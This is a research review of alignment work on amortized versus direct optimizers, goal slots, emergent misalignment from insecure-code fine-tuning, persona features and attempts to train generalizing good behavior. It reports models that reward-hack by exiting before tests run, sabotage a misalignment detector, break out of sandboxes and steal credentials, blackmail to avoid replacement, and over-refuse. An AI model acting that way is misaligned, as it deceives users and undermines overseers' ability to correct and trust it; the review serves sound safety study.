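*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, which Millidge wrote for the AI safety company Conjecture, draws a related distinction between direct optimizers, which search for an action on the spot, and amortized optimizers, which rely on learned habits. An amortized optimizer does most of its computing during training, and that computation is spread over every later use.

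Direct and amortized optimizers should behave differently out of distribution. With enough computing time, a direct optimizer can find actions unlike anything it has done before, so its behavior depends almost entirely on its objective. An amortized optimizer is limited by how far its network generalizes, and it will tend to act much as it did in training. Millidge therefore expects amortized systems to be safer and less prone to sudden jumps in capability, and thinks their training data matters as well as their reward. On this account, the claim that capabilities generalize further than goals applies much better to direct optimizers than to amortized ones.

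The mouse looks amortized. The Sokoban network is a mixture, because training gave it a habit of building plans but it builds a new plan each time. Millidge describes mesa-optimizers as direct optimizers that form inside amortized ones. He considered strong ones unlikely in the networks of the time because most of those ran through their layers once and could not loop. The Sokoban network can loop, both between its layers and from one move to the next, so finding a search there is not very surprising. People are mixtures too, according to research that Millidge cites. They act mostly from habit when tired or distracted, and can plan when a problem is new and they have the energy.

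### The argument from compression

Defenders of goal slots accept that flexibility has drawbacks but think that varied training makes it worthwhile. *What's General-Purpose Search*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022), explains why trained systems might develop a search that works on many kinds of problem. Training tends to find solutions that leave most of a network's parameters free to vary, which favors compact ones, and a single search that handles a thousand tasks is more compact than a thousand sets of habits.

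Wentworth imagines a search that breaks a problem into smaller ones, since listing every action and scoring the results would be hopelessly slow. For example, a person planning a trip first decides to fly, then has to work out how to get to the airport, which may require finding the car keys. Each smaller problem comes with a new goal, so the search needs somewhere to store the current one. If trained systems search this way, they have a goal slot because they couldn't work without one.

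The argument is informal. When Wentworth raised it in reply to Belrose and Pope's essay, one of the two asked for a rigorous definition of search and suggested that networks are biased either against search or toward harmless kinds of it. Wentworth answered that nobody has a good definition yet, but that this doesn't make the idea confused. He also doubted, though with low confidence, that an internal general-purpose search would save space in current architectures, and he expected most of the danger to come from future architectures. The two sides therefore disagreed less about current networks than their slogans suggest.

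Both arguments are compatible with the Sokoban network. A table of moves for every arrangement of walls, boxes and targets would be impossibly large, and the network learned a compact procedure that works for nearly all of them. It was trained only to fill targets, and it seems to have no way to represent another use for them. Similarly, the edits to the mouse could move its target, or strengthen one existing attraction at the expense of another, but they couldn't give it a new kind of goal. If this pattern holds for larger systems, a slot will hold only the kinds of goal that varied in training. That could still be a very wide range for a system trained to follow all kinds of instructions.

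### Retargeting the search

A goal slot would also help people control the system, because they could write a new goal into it. Wentworth calls this "retargeting the search". It assumes that a trained AI contains a general-purpose search and has a concept close to what people want, such as "what the user intends". With good enough tools for reading networks, engineers could find that concept and write it into the slot. They would no longer have to hope that training had produced the right goal, though they would still have to decide which goal is right.

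The edits to the mouse are a crude version of this, and their partial success fits some of the objections. One is that useful searches depend on rules of thumb that suit a particular goal. A chess program has learned which positions tend to win. If someone changed its goal to keeping as many pawns as possible, its search would still run, but the rules it learned for choosing which moves to consider would be mostly wrong. The Sokoban network would have the same problem, because its preferences are partly built into the way it searches.

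A related objection is that the plan a system settles on may depend mostly on the part that proposes plans. Replacing the part that judges them would then change little, whether the system considers ten plans or a million. In best-of-n selection, for example, the reward model can only choose among answers the language model has written.

Critics have also pointed out that retargeting needs very good tools, because an engineer who has found only half of a goal slot can't do much with it. This can easily happen, as it did with the mouse, where the 11 cheese channels identified turned out not to be all of them. By contrast, even a slight ability to read activations can help when two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, because one could point out that the other is processing something about pathogens. Timing is also a problem. Early on, a system may not yet have the concept that its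 developers want to write in, and later it may already be capable enough to be dangerous.

One critic expected that nobody could retarget an adult human, even with complete access to the brain. That would be easy to explain if Byrnes is right that people's goals are made of the same concepts as the rest of their knowledge.

Soares's argument is strongest for a system that stores its goal in a separate slot, because that system can keep all its skill while the slot holds the wrong goal. But engineers who could reach the slot could replace the goal and keep the skill, as they can with a reward model, though the new goal might still be only close to the one they intended. In a network with no slot, a wrong goal isn't stored in any one place, so engineers would have to correct it with more training, without being sure what that training will teach.

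## Language models trained on insecure code

Extra training can teach a network much more than anyone intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which means they gave the finished model a short round of further training. They used 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. When the researchers then asked about other subjects, the model sometimes praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions or offered dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

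The best-known figure for the effect is that 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that this figure comes from eight questions the original team selected afterward because they showed interesting behavior. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The team also tested other models. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model built for programming.

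### The same code, requested for a class

Betley's team trained one kind of control model on secure answers to the same requests. They trained another on the insecure answers, but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a course on security. Neither control gave misaligned answers to the unrelated questions, so insecure code alone can't be the cause of the misalignment. Giving a teacher a flawed example is helpful, while slipping the same flaw into a stranger's program is not, so the request changes what the code implies about whoever wrote it.

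Some models in the teaching control later turned out to be more misaligned than they had first appeared. Dubiński and colleagues put the unrelated questions inside a note about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with the note and almost never without it. Models trained on secure code behaved well with or without the note. In GPT-4o the rate with the note was only 0.3%, so the correction applies mainly to GPT-4.1.

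GPT-4o models trained on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations showed a similar pattern. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, they gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of plain questions. When an instruction told them to format the answer as a Python string, the models trained on 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 25% of the time. A developer who asked only the plain questions would probably have missed the misalignment.

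### How widely the effect occurs

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 unfinished sentences. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, wrote that it would end the friendship, while the insecure-code version described hunting the person down with a gun. Because any fine-tuning can do some damage, they counted a model as emergently misaligned only if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version.

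GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open models did so in both of their training runs, and those two each have more than 200 billion parameters. Training on reckless medical advice, however, made all 12 models worse on the same sentences. This requires less generalization, because advice that endangers patients already has a lot in common with questions about harming people.

Other studies support the effect but suggest it isn't universal. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning but found it very sensitive to minor features of the data. Its misaligned models at first seemed to recover after a handful of good examples, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 13 sets of training data and measured eight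 kinds of bad behavior, including deception and flattery. Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no change, but models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in what they did wrong.

### What happened to the models' abilities

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned four models on the original data and tested the models' behavior and knowledge. The table gives the average alignment score of each model's answers to the eight original questions, where 100 is best.

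| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, none of the four models showed a detectable drop in score after training on insecure code. GPT-4o and Qwen3 scored about 2.3 percentage points lower, which is within the margin of error, and Qwen3.5 scored higher. The test used only 228 questions, so it could have missed a small loss. It also covered familiar academic subjects, so it shows that the models kept their knowledge but not that their skills carried over to anything new.

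Some measures are harder to classify as evidence of a wrong goal or a missing skill. Dubiński and colleagues cite an accuracy of 47.4% for emergently misaligned models on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. That is lower than before the training, but a model gets the same score whether it has forgotten the right answer or knows it and says something else.

At least one ability, role-playing, did get worse. Costa and Vicente asked the models to play 100 different characters and to rate moral statements from 0 to 5 as each one. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its ratings before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code, and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Its characters became cruder and less consistent. The model could still follow instructions, since it made no mistakes on a simple lookup task with the same answer format.

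Training in the opposite direction can also leave knowledge mostly unchanged. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a small model to follow a written set of rules, and its scores on science questions and instruction following ended up close to where they started.

### A feature that turns the effect up and down

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, in this case 2.1 million. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and researchers can often guess its meaning from the texts that activate it most.

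They ran the same 44 prompts through the model before and after misaligned fine-tuning and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then tested these by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction v to the activations h while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. For ten features, strengthening them made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening them made the misaligned versions behave better. The most powerful of these was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others responded to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

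The effect extended beyond code. Fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance produced even more misalignment than the insecure code did. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also made models broadly misaligned, and some of these models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. Reinforcement learning gives the model only a score for each answer, which carries much less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues therefore took the result as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify because the model already has a representation of it.

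The effect was also easy to reverse. After 35 training steps on 120 examples of secure code, GPT-4o's misaligned answers almost disappeared. *An Emergent Mirage* is a reason to be careful with such quick recoveries, and so is a later test in which Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned GPT-4o models on 10,000 examples of good conversation. The models then passed the plain questions but still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when told to write in the Python format, which the original model never did.

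Later work found similar features in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that misaligned training strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play and weakened those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity, although most of the features that changed had no obvious link to alignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) located persona directions before any misaligned training, then intervened on them and compared the results with interventions on random directions. Locating the directions first gives better evidence that the training uses something already in the model, because the training might have created a feature found only afterward.

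### The persona selection account

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer a general explanation. Language models first learn to predict huge amounts of text written by and about people, which requires them to model many kinds of character, or personas. Developers then train the model to answer users as one particular character, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. The account has four steps:

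1. Early training gives the model a range of possible personas, including guesses about what the Assistant is like.
2. Each later training example acts as evidence. Personas that would have given that answer gain weight, and the others lose it.
3. The result is still a range of personas, so the context of a conversation can bring out different ones.
4. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

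If the evidence worked exactly as in probability theory, the odds between a malicious and an honest persona after training data D would be

$$\frac{P(\text{mal}\mid D)}{P(\text{hon}\mid D)}=\frac{P(\text{mal})}{P(\text{hon})}\prod_i \frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{mal})}{P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{hon})},$$

where each x is a request and each y is the answer in the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the honest persona starts out 1,000 times as likely. A malicious programmer slips in a flaw half the time, and an honest one leaves a flaw by accident 5% of the time. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of malice by ten, and three answers are enough to make the two equally likely. If the user has asked for the flaw, both personas would supply it, so the odds don't change. That explains the teaching control.

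Taken literally, the formula implies that 6,000 examples would make the malicious persona practically certain, but GPT-4o gave mostly acceptable answers. A third persona, decent in general but careless or hostile when writing code, fits the data just as well. Few such characters appear in books or on websites, which may be why models don't simply settle on this persona. Marks and colleagues themselves think that treating fine-tuning as pure updating on evidence is somewhat too strong.

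Schreiber and Goldstein tested copies of their models saved during training and found that the models had learned, on average, 93% of the insecure-coding task before any misalignment was detectable. This timing is also a problem for the idea that models learn the task by adopting a malicious persona, because misalignment should then appear as they learn it. But the persona may shift before the tests can detect it. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while measured misalignment was still zero.

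To try to prevent this effect, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction saying that it was a malicious, evil assistant. The instruction was meant to explain the bad code away, and it did reduce misalignment in ordinary conversations. But the models also gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Truth-seeking doesn't suggest a malicious character, so the cue may have been little more than the instruction's similarity in form to the one used in training. That looks more like a habit tied to a context than the model adopting the most plausible persona.

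Costa and Vicente suggest that training may also damage the mechanism that keeps characters distinct, possibly alongside a shift toward a darker Assistant. Domingues and colleagues note that researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data, so nobody can yet say which is right.

### Misalignment from learning to cheat

Nobody would deliberately train a commercial model to write insecure code, but models often learn to reward hack during reinforcement learning, earning a high reward without doing the task as intended. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether reward hacking could have the same broad effect as training on insecure code. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, MacDiarmid's team told a model about several cheats, either in its prompts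 or in invented documents added to its training, and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production environments. One cheat ends the program with a success code before the tests have run.

The model that learned to cheat also learned to deceive. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and hid its aims from users. When researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting misalignment, it deliberately produced a weak one. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation but not in programming. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed greatly reduced the other bad behavior, while strict warnings against cheating made that behavior worse. The persona account predicts that permission would help. Marks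 and colleagues compare it to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models. Most of them learned to cheat, but the broader misalignment was inconsistent. In one version, a 7-billion-parameter model behaved badly in 65% of trials of a test about framing a colleague, yet gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of Betley's questions. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that reward hacking increased deception and sabotage of oversight without causing any misalignment on their main test. However, *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* reports that even examples of cheating on low-stakes tasks led to some answers about subjugating humanity.

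In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, the size of Anthropic's Opus, on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorized attacks. But when the trained model had no grader to satisfy, it seemed well aligned, and the researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or cared about reward beyond the current task.

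### Whether a persona is a goal

In the insecure-code models, a disposition learned in one field spread to many others, about as widely as the models' knowledge. If they had learned only the narrowest disposition that fits the insecure code, which is to put flaws in Python programs, they would have gone on giving good medical advice. The agent that ran past the coin was different, because its goal stayed tied to a feature of its training levels, the right-hand end. The spread in the insecure-code models counts against the view that skills spread further than goals. It also gives some hope that good dispositions could spread in the same way, which OpenAI has since tried to achieve.

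The spread of misbehavior is still a problem for developers who want to choose a model's goal. The same training answers were consistent with both a narrow bad habit and general malice, and nobody chose the malice. This supports Soares's premise that training leaves the goal underdetermined, even though the case contradicts the usual picture of what goes wrong. When other data diluted the bad code, however, the misbehavior did stay tied to a proxy, the format of the training examples.

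On a different reading, the results show that character can change without much change in skill, even in a network with no known search procedure and no separate part that holds a goal. The models kept most of their measured knowledge while their character changed, and a little further training changed it back. The toxic persona feature is something like a dial for character. That is a problem for Belrose and Pope's picture of many separate habits, because training on code should then have left most of the other habits alone, whereas many of them evidently share a control.

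Wang and colleagues could steer the model's character, but this falls well short of showing that the model has a separate part that could hold any goal. They had to limit the steering because stronger steering made the model incoherent, so what they adjusted isn't fully separate from the model's competence. The steering also selects among kinds of character that the model learned from text. Nobody has shown that it could give the model an arbitrary new objective, such as maximizing the number of red cars in Ohio.

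Soares's argument about constraints depends on a system having an aim that persists and outweighs its other dispositions. Most of the evidence from models trained on insecure code doesn't show such an aim. The same model gives one vicious answer and then several decent ones, and its advice to rob a bank doesn't advance any plan of its own. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. These models' malice may be like a bad temper, which affects everything a person does but isn't a goal.

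However, a persona can have goals, as a character in a novel does. Marks and colleagues ask whether everything goal-directed in such a system comes from the Assistant, and they leave the question open. On one view, the model runs the Assistant the way an operating system runs a program, and has no goals beyond the Assistant's. On another, training adds a simple mechanism that switches between personas, for instance to whichever one keeps users engaged. The system would then pursue engagement even though no persona had that goal, much as best-of-n selection can produce high-scoring answers from a model that isn't aiming for a high score.

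Qi and colleagues' model comes closest to what Soares describes, because it used long sequences of skilled actions to get a high score and tried to get around the monitors. Its apparent aim, a grader's approval, was also the most closely tied to training, because that is what training had rewarded. OpenAI calls this reward-seeking, and its definition includes seeking a grader's approval either for its own sake or to protect some other objective. The two would look the same until approval and the other objective conflicted.

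Resistance to correction would be better evidence of a persistent aim than malicious talk. The insecure-code models had no opportunity to resist the training that corrected them, so their quick recovery is only weak evidence against such an aim. MacDiarmid's model had an opportunity when researchers asked it for the detection tool, and it sabotaged the work. This is a small example of what Soares predicts, but it doesn't show whether the model was protecting a goal or acting like a saboteur in a story.

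## Two OpenAI attempts to train alignment that carries over

Training a language model on insecure code can make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. In 2026, OpenAI researchers tried to make good behavior spread in the same way. One team rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness, and the model did better on most of the team's other tests. Another team trained a model on documents about well-behaved AIs before its reasoning training, and the benefit mostly disappeared on tests unlike the documents.

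### Rewarding truthfulness and other traits

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes training for 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm, and corrigibility. A language model wrote conversations that test each trait in 12 fields, from medicine to music, and each conversation has its own marking scheme. In one, a user writing about turmeric for Crohn's disease asks whether a study the model cited earlier is real. The scheme rewards a clear retraction with no invented citations.

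The team trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of compute. One trained only on the standard reinforcement learning data. For the other, the team replaced 5% of that data with the trait conversations. On new trait conversations, the standard model scored 0.406 and the trait-trained model scored 0.607. On corrigibility, the trait-trained model scored 0.468, compared with 0.264 for the standard model, but this was still one of its two lowest scores among the seven traits tested.

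The team then used 53 evaluations that other researchers or other OpenAI teams had built independently. These covered subjects such as deception, cheating at programming and health advice. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and the average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and three losses were statistically significant.

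In another run, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. This model beat the standard one on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by 11.3 points on average. On programming problems that nobody can solve honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Health conversations contain no instructions about programming tests, so this is a fairly clear case of good behavior carrying over to another field. A model trained on trait conversations that excluded health and science also improved on health tests.

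### Other explanations for the gains

Rewarding the traits produced significant gains on seven of ten representative tests. When the team used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following, the model showed no significant gain on any of the ten, so the conversations alone don't explain the improvement.

Refusals explain some of the trait-trained model's advantage. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the standard model. In everyday conversations, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore also compared the models on only the requests that neither refused. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

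However, seven of those 20 evaluations measure the trained traits themselves. On the other 13, the average gain works out at about 0.06. Scores barely change on tests of scheming (+0.002) and of deception in the model's written reasoning (−0.003), but improve much more on the impossible programming problems (+0.218). The improvement is broad, but less even than the count of 44 out of 53 suggests.

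A model might also behave well only because it recognizes a test. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use data from real ChatGPT traffic, which a model is less likely to recognize as a test. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but by an average of only 3.6 points. It also didn't become harder to monitor in three kinds of test, where a second model that read its reasoning detected bad behavior at least as well as before. Some bad behavior remained common, such as deceptive tool use, which fell from 91.3% to 67.8% in one test.

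### Hostile prompts and harmful fine-tuning

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the improvement would last when someone tried to undo it. They instructed the model at the start of a conversation to play a particular character, and averaged its scores over five health and mental health evaluations.

| Character in the prompt | Standard model | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
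| Careless medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Giver of forbidden mental health advice | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful characters lowered the trait-trained model's scores much less than the other model's, while the careful adviser helped both about equally. So the training didn't simply make the model ignore instructions about character. But all of these tests concern health, which was one of the 12 training fields.

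The team then fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which makes many models misbehave in other areas too. On a general test of misalignment, the score fell by 0.36 for a model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning, but by only 0.08 for the trait-trained model. On questions about the model's own goals and preferences, the scores fell by 0.46 and 0.07 respectively. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, they fell by 0.35 and 0.31. The trait-trained model learned to give bad medical advice almost as readily, but its bad behavior spread much less to other areas.

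That comparison has a serious gap, which Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. Their comparison model had missed all the reinforcement learning, not just the trait conversations. Any long period of reinforcement learning might make a model's behavior harder to change, whatever the training rewards.

These tests are relevant to Soares's forecast, but the pressure on the model's alignment came from people using prompts and training data, while its abilities stayed roughly the same. In the sharp left turn, the pressure comes from the system's own growing competence.

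### Reading about well-behaved AIs

The reading experiment followed up *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). Tice and colleagues suspected that language models behave badly partly because they are trained on so much text about AIs behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI, and then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action.

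A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. When about 1% of the training text consisted of invented documents about AIs that behaved well in similar scenarios, the rate fell to 9%. Documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51%. The researchers also tested the models on questions based on textbooks, for which they had written no documents. On these questions, the documents about well-behaved AIs lowered the rate from 40% to 6%.

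The difference remained after further training on conversations and preferences. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the final rates were 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the one trained on text about good AIs. Training on this text lowered the average score across seven capability tests by 2 to 4 points. Tice and colleagues didn't try reinforcement learning for reasoning, which leading developers now use heavily. They found that training on the text didn't prevent misalignment from narrow harmful fine-tuning.

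In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, tried the method on a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. Midtraining is a stage between general training on text and the later training that turns a model into an assistant. One copy was trained on 230,000 of Tice's documents about good AIs, roughly 340 million tokens (words or pieces of words). A second copy was trained on as many about bad AIs, and a third on neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

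On the multiple-choice scenarios from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. On five of the seven tests that used conversations, the models trained on good and bad documents scored about the same. On the other two, the model trained on good documents did better on a test about blackmail, and the model trained on bad documents did better on one about concern for human well-being. On tests where the model acts as an agent, such as the impossible programming problems, the models' average scores did not differ significantly.

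The documents had no clear effect on ability. The three models' scores did not differ significantly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, or on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems.

Strangely, the model did at least as well on the conversation tests after training on either group of documents as it did after training on neither. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that, after later training, their model trained on text about bad AIs chose fewer misaligned actions than the one trained on ordinary text. Korbak and colleagues suggest that training on any text about alignment may make the subject more salient to a model, which could help it learn good behavior afterward. If so, models don't simply come to resemble the AIs described in their training data.

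### What could explain the contrast

Reward acts directly on what a model does, while reading about how some AIs behave gives it information it may or may not use. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) observed this difference in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model had read about a charter of fair rules for choosing crews. It then went through reinforcement learning on cases where the charter and the lowest price favored the same crew. Afterward, it often reasoned about the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

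Training on documents seems to work better when training on examples of the behavior follows it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents that explained a set of principles and then on conversations that followed those principles. They tested the models as company email agents that could act unethically to avoid being replaced. The rate of unethical actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced the rate nearly as much. Korbak's models were trained only on the documents, so the lack of examples may partly explain their result.

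The two experiments also differed in timing. Jagadeesh's team rewarded good traits throughout reinforcement learning and tested the model right afterward. In Korbak's experiment, the models trained on other things for a long time between reading the documents and being tested. During that training, most of the conversation scores improved in all three models, by more than any effect of the documents.

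But later reinforcement learning doesn't always erase the effects of training on documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained an Anthropic model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about the company's written principles for its models. This lowered the rate of blackmail in a test from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefits of training on documents about the principles lasted through reinforcement learning. That reinforcement learning, however, rewarded harmless behavior, which the documents also encouraged, whereas Korbak's rewarded correct answers in mathematics and programming.

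The amount of text a model is first trained on probably matters less than the fine-tuning that follows. Baines and colleagues trained a model on 190 million tokens about the charter and its world, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two conflicted in the test, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples (2%) so that the cheapest crew was chosen against the charter, the rate fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

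CoinRun agents learned to go for the coin when researchers moved it in 2% of the training levels. In both cases, a few examples that separated two goals had a large effect. Developers can benefit from this if they find such examples and label them correctly, but a few wrong ones in the data could teach a model the wrong goal.

The kind of data also matters. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on 3 million tokens of conversations in which it advised people with ethical dilemmas. This worked as well on their tests as 85 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble those tests, and better on a broader assessment. The advice explained why some actions were better than others. Tice's documents also described reasons, but they were mostly stories and articles about other AIs rather than answers the model might give.

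The similarity between training and tests doesn't fully explain the contrast. Tice's original questions were very close to the training documents, since the researchers had written thousands of documents for each question. That helps explain why the effect faded when Korbak used other tests. But Jagadeesh's team also found gains on impossible programming problems, tests of scheming and tests of compliance with OpenAI's rules. These tests look different from conversations about turmeric, but many of them depend on honesty, which the training rewarded directly. Jagadeesh's team accepts this, and regards a shared tendency behind different tests as part of its hypothesis.

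No one has yet taught the same model the same lessons through reward in one run and through documents in another. The most plausible explanation so far is that Korbak's later training neither demonstrated nor rewarded what the documents described. Results from Li and from Baines and colleagues support this. But Korbak's experiment used only one model and one set of documents, so better documents might still have worked without examples.

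### Skill and alignment over the same change

Both OpenAI experiments measured abilities as well as alignment. In Jagadeesh's, the trait-trained model scored 4.7 points higher than the standard one on GPQA and 7.1 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering, so training for good behavior didn't reduce its skill on either test. But these tests measure how much skill the model had, not how far a newly learned skill would carry into unfamiliar work. Korbak's GPQA and Codeforces scores don't measure that either, because the model had just trained on similar problems.

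To compare the two, researchers would have to teach a skill and a trait in one field and test both in another. For example, they could train a model on health conversations both to work out the cause of a patient's symptoms and to admit what it doesn't know. They could then ask it to find the cause of a factory breakdown and see whether it still admits uncertainty. For each, they could calculate

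$$\text{share carried over} = \frac{\text{gain in the new field}}{\text{gain in the training field}}.$$

If capabilities generalize further than goals, a larger share of the training gain should carry over for diagnosis than for honesty. Neither OpenAI experiment provides both shares. Jagadeesh's model gained 20.1 points on new trait conversations and 9.1 on the independent evaluations, which would give a share of 45%. But points on different tests aren't equivalent, and there is no matching figure for a skill.

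Baines and colleagues come a little closer, since they tested reading on both kinds of lesson. In the crew-assignment world, they fine-tuned models on five of the charter's seven rules and tested them on the other two, which the models had only read about. Reading increased how often one model followed those two rules from 19% to 53%, and another from 26% to 37%. In a separate experiment, models read about an invented version of the programming language Python. The researchers then fine-tuned them on examples that demonstrated four of its unusual rules and left out four others. The models used the four omitted rules less as the fine-tuning went on.

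Knowing a programming language is much more like a skill than a value, and here it carried over no better than the charter did. This suggests that lessons learned from reading can fail to carry over, whatever their subject. But the two settings are too different for a fair comparison, and both experiments taught a few invented rules rather than the general skills that Soares's argument is about.

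### How strongly scores rise together

Comparing finished models provides another kind of evidence. If performance on many tests depends on one broad ability, a model that does well on one test should tend to do well on the others. Researchers measure this with the correlation between two tests across models, which is 1 if the tests rank the models identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They also calculate the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models.

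Jagadeesh and colleagues did this for 33 alignment evaluations and 13 OpenAI models. The average correlation was only 0.107, though chance would rarely have produced more than 0.029. The first component accounted for 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% by chance. When they removed the part of each score that correlated with general capability, the average correlation fell to 0.063.

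The figures for capability tests are much higher. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations, some of them the same model with different settings. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation across ten benchmarks and 156 models. But not every alignment study finds a low figure. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models from nine providers on 37 kinds of behavior and found a much stronger common factor.

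| Analysis | Tests | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | 33, alignment | 13 | 0.107 | 28.2% |
| Petrova and Burden | 37, alignment | 24 | 0.54 | 60.2% |
| Zhu | 12, capability | 96 | 0.79 | 79.4% |

The two columns on the right are related. If every pair among k tests had the same correlation r, the first component would account for a share of

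$$\frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k}.$$

This gives 81% with Zhu's numbers, close to the real figure, but only 13% with those of Jagadeesh and colleagues, less than half their real figure. Part of that gap is due to chance, because 13 models are very few for 33 tests. The rest suggests that scores on some groups of alignment tests rise together, while others are unrelated or even move in opposite directions.

Alignment tests can conflict, which capability tests rarely do. One test may reward a model for refusing dangerous requests, and another may penalize it for refusing harmless ones that look dangerous. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examined three tests of refusal whose average correlation was −0.18. When the researchers reversed the scoring of one test, so that all three measured strictness, the average rose to 0.78. Strictness had affected all three original scores, but stricter models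 didn't always score better. Among Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviors, self-preservation was the one such exception, and it tended to go against the rest.

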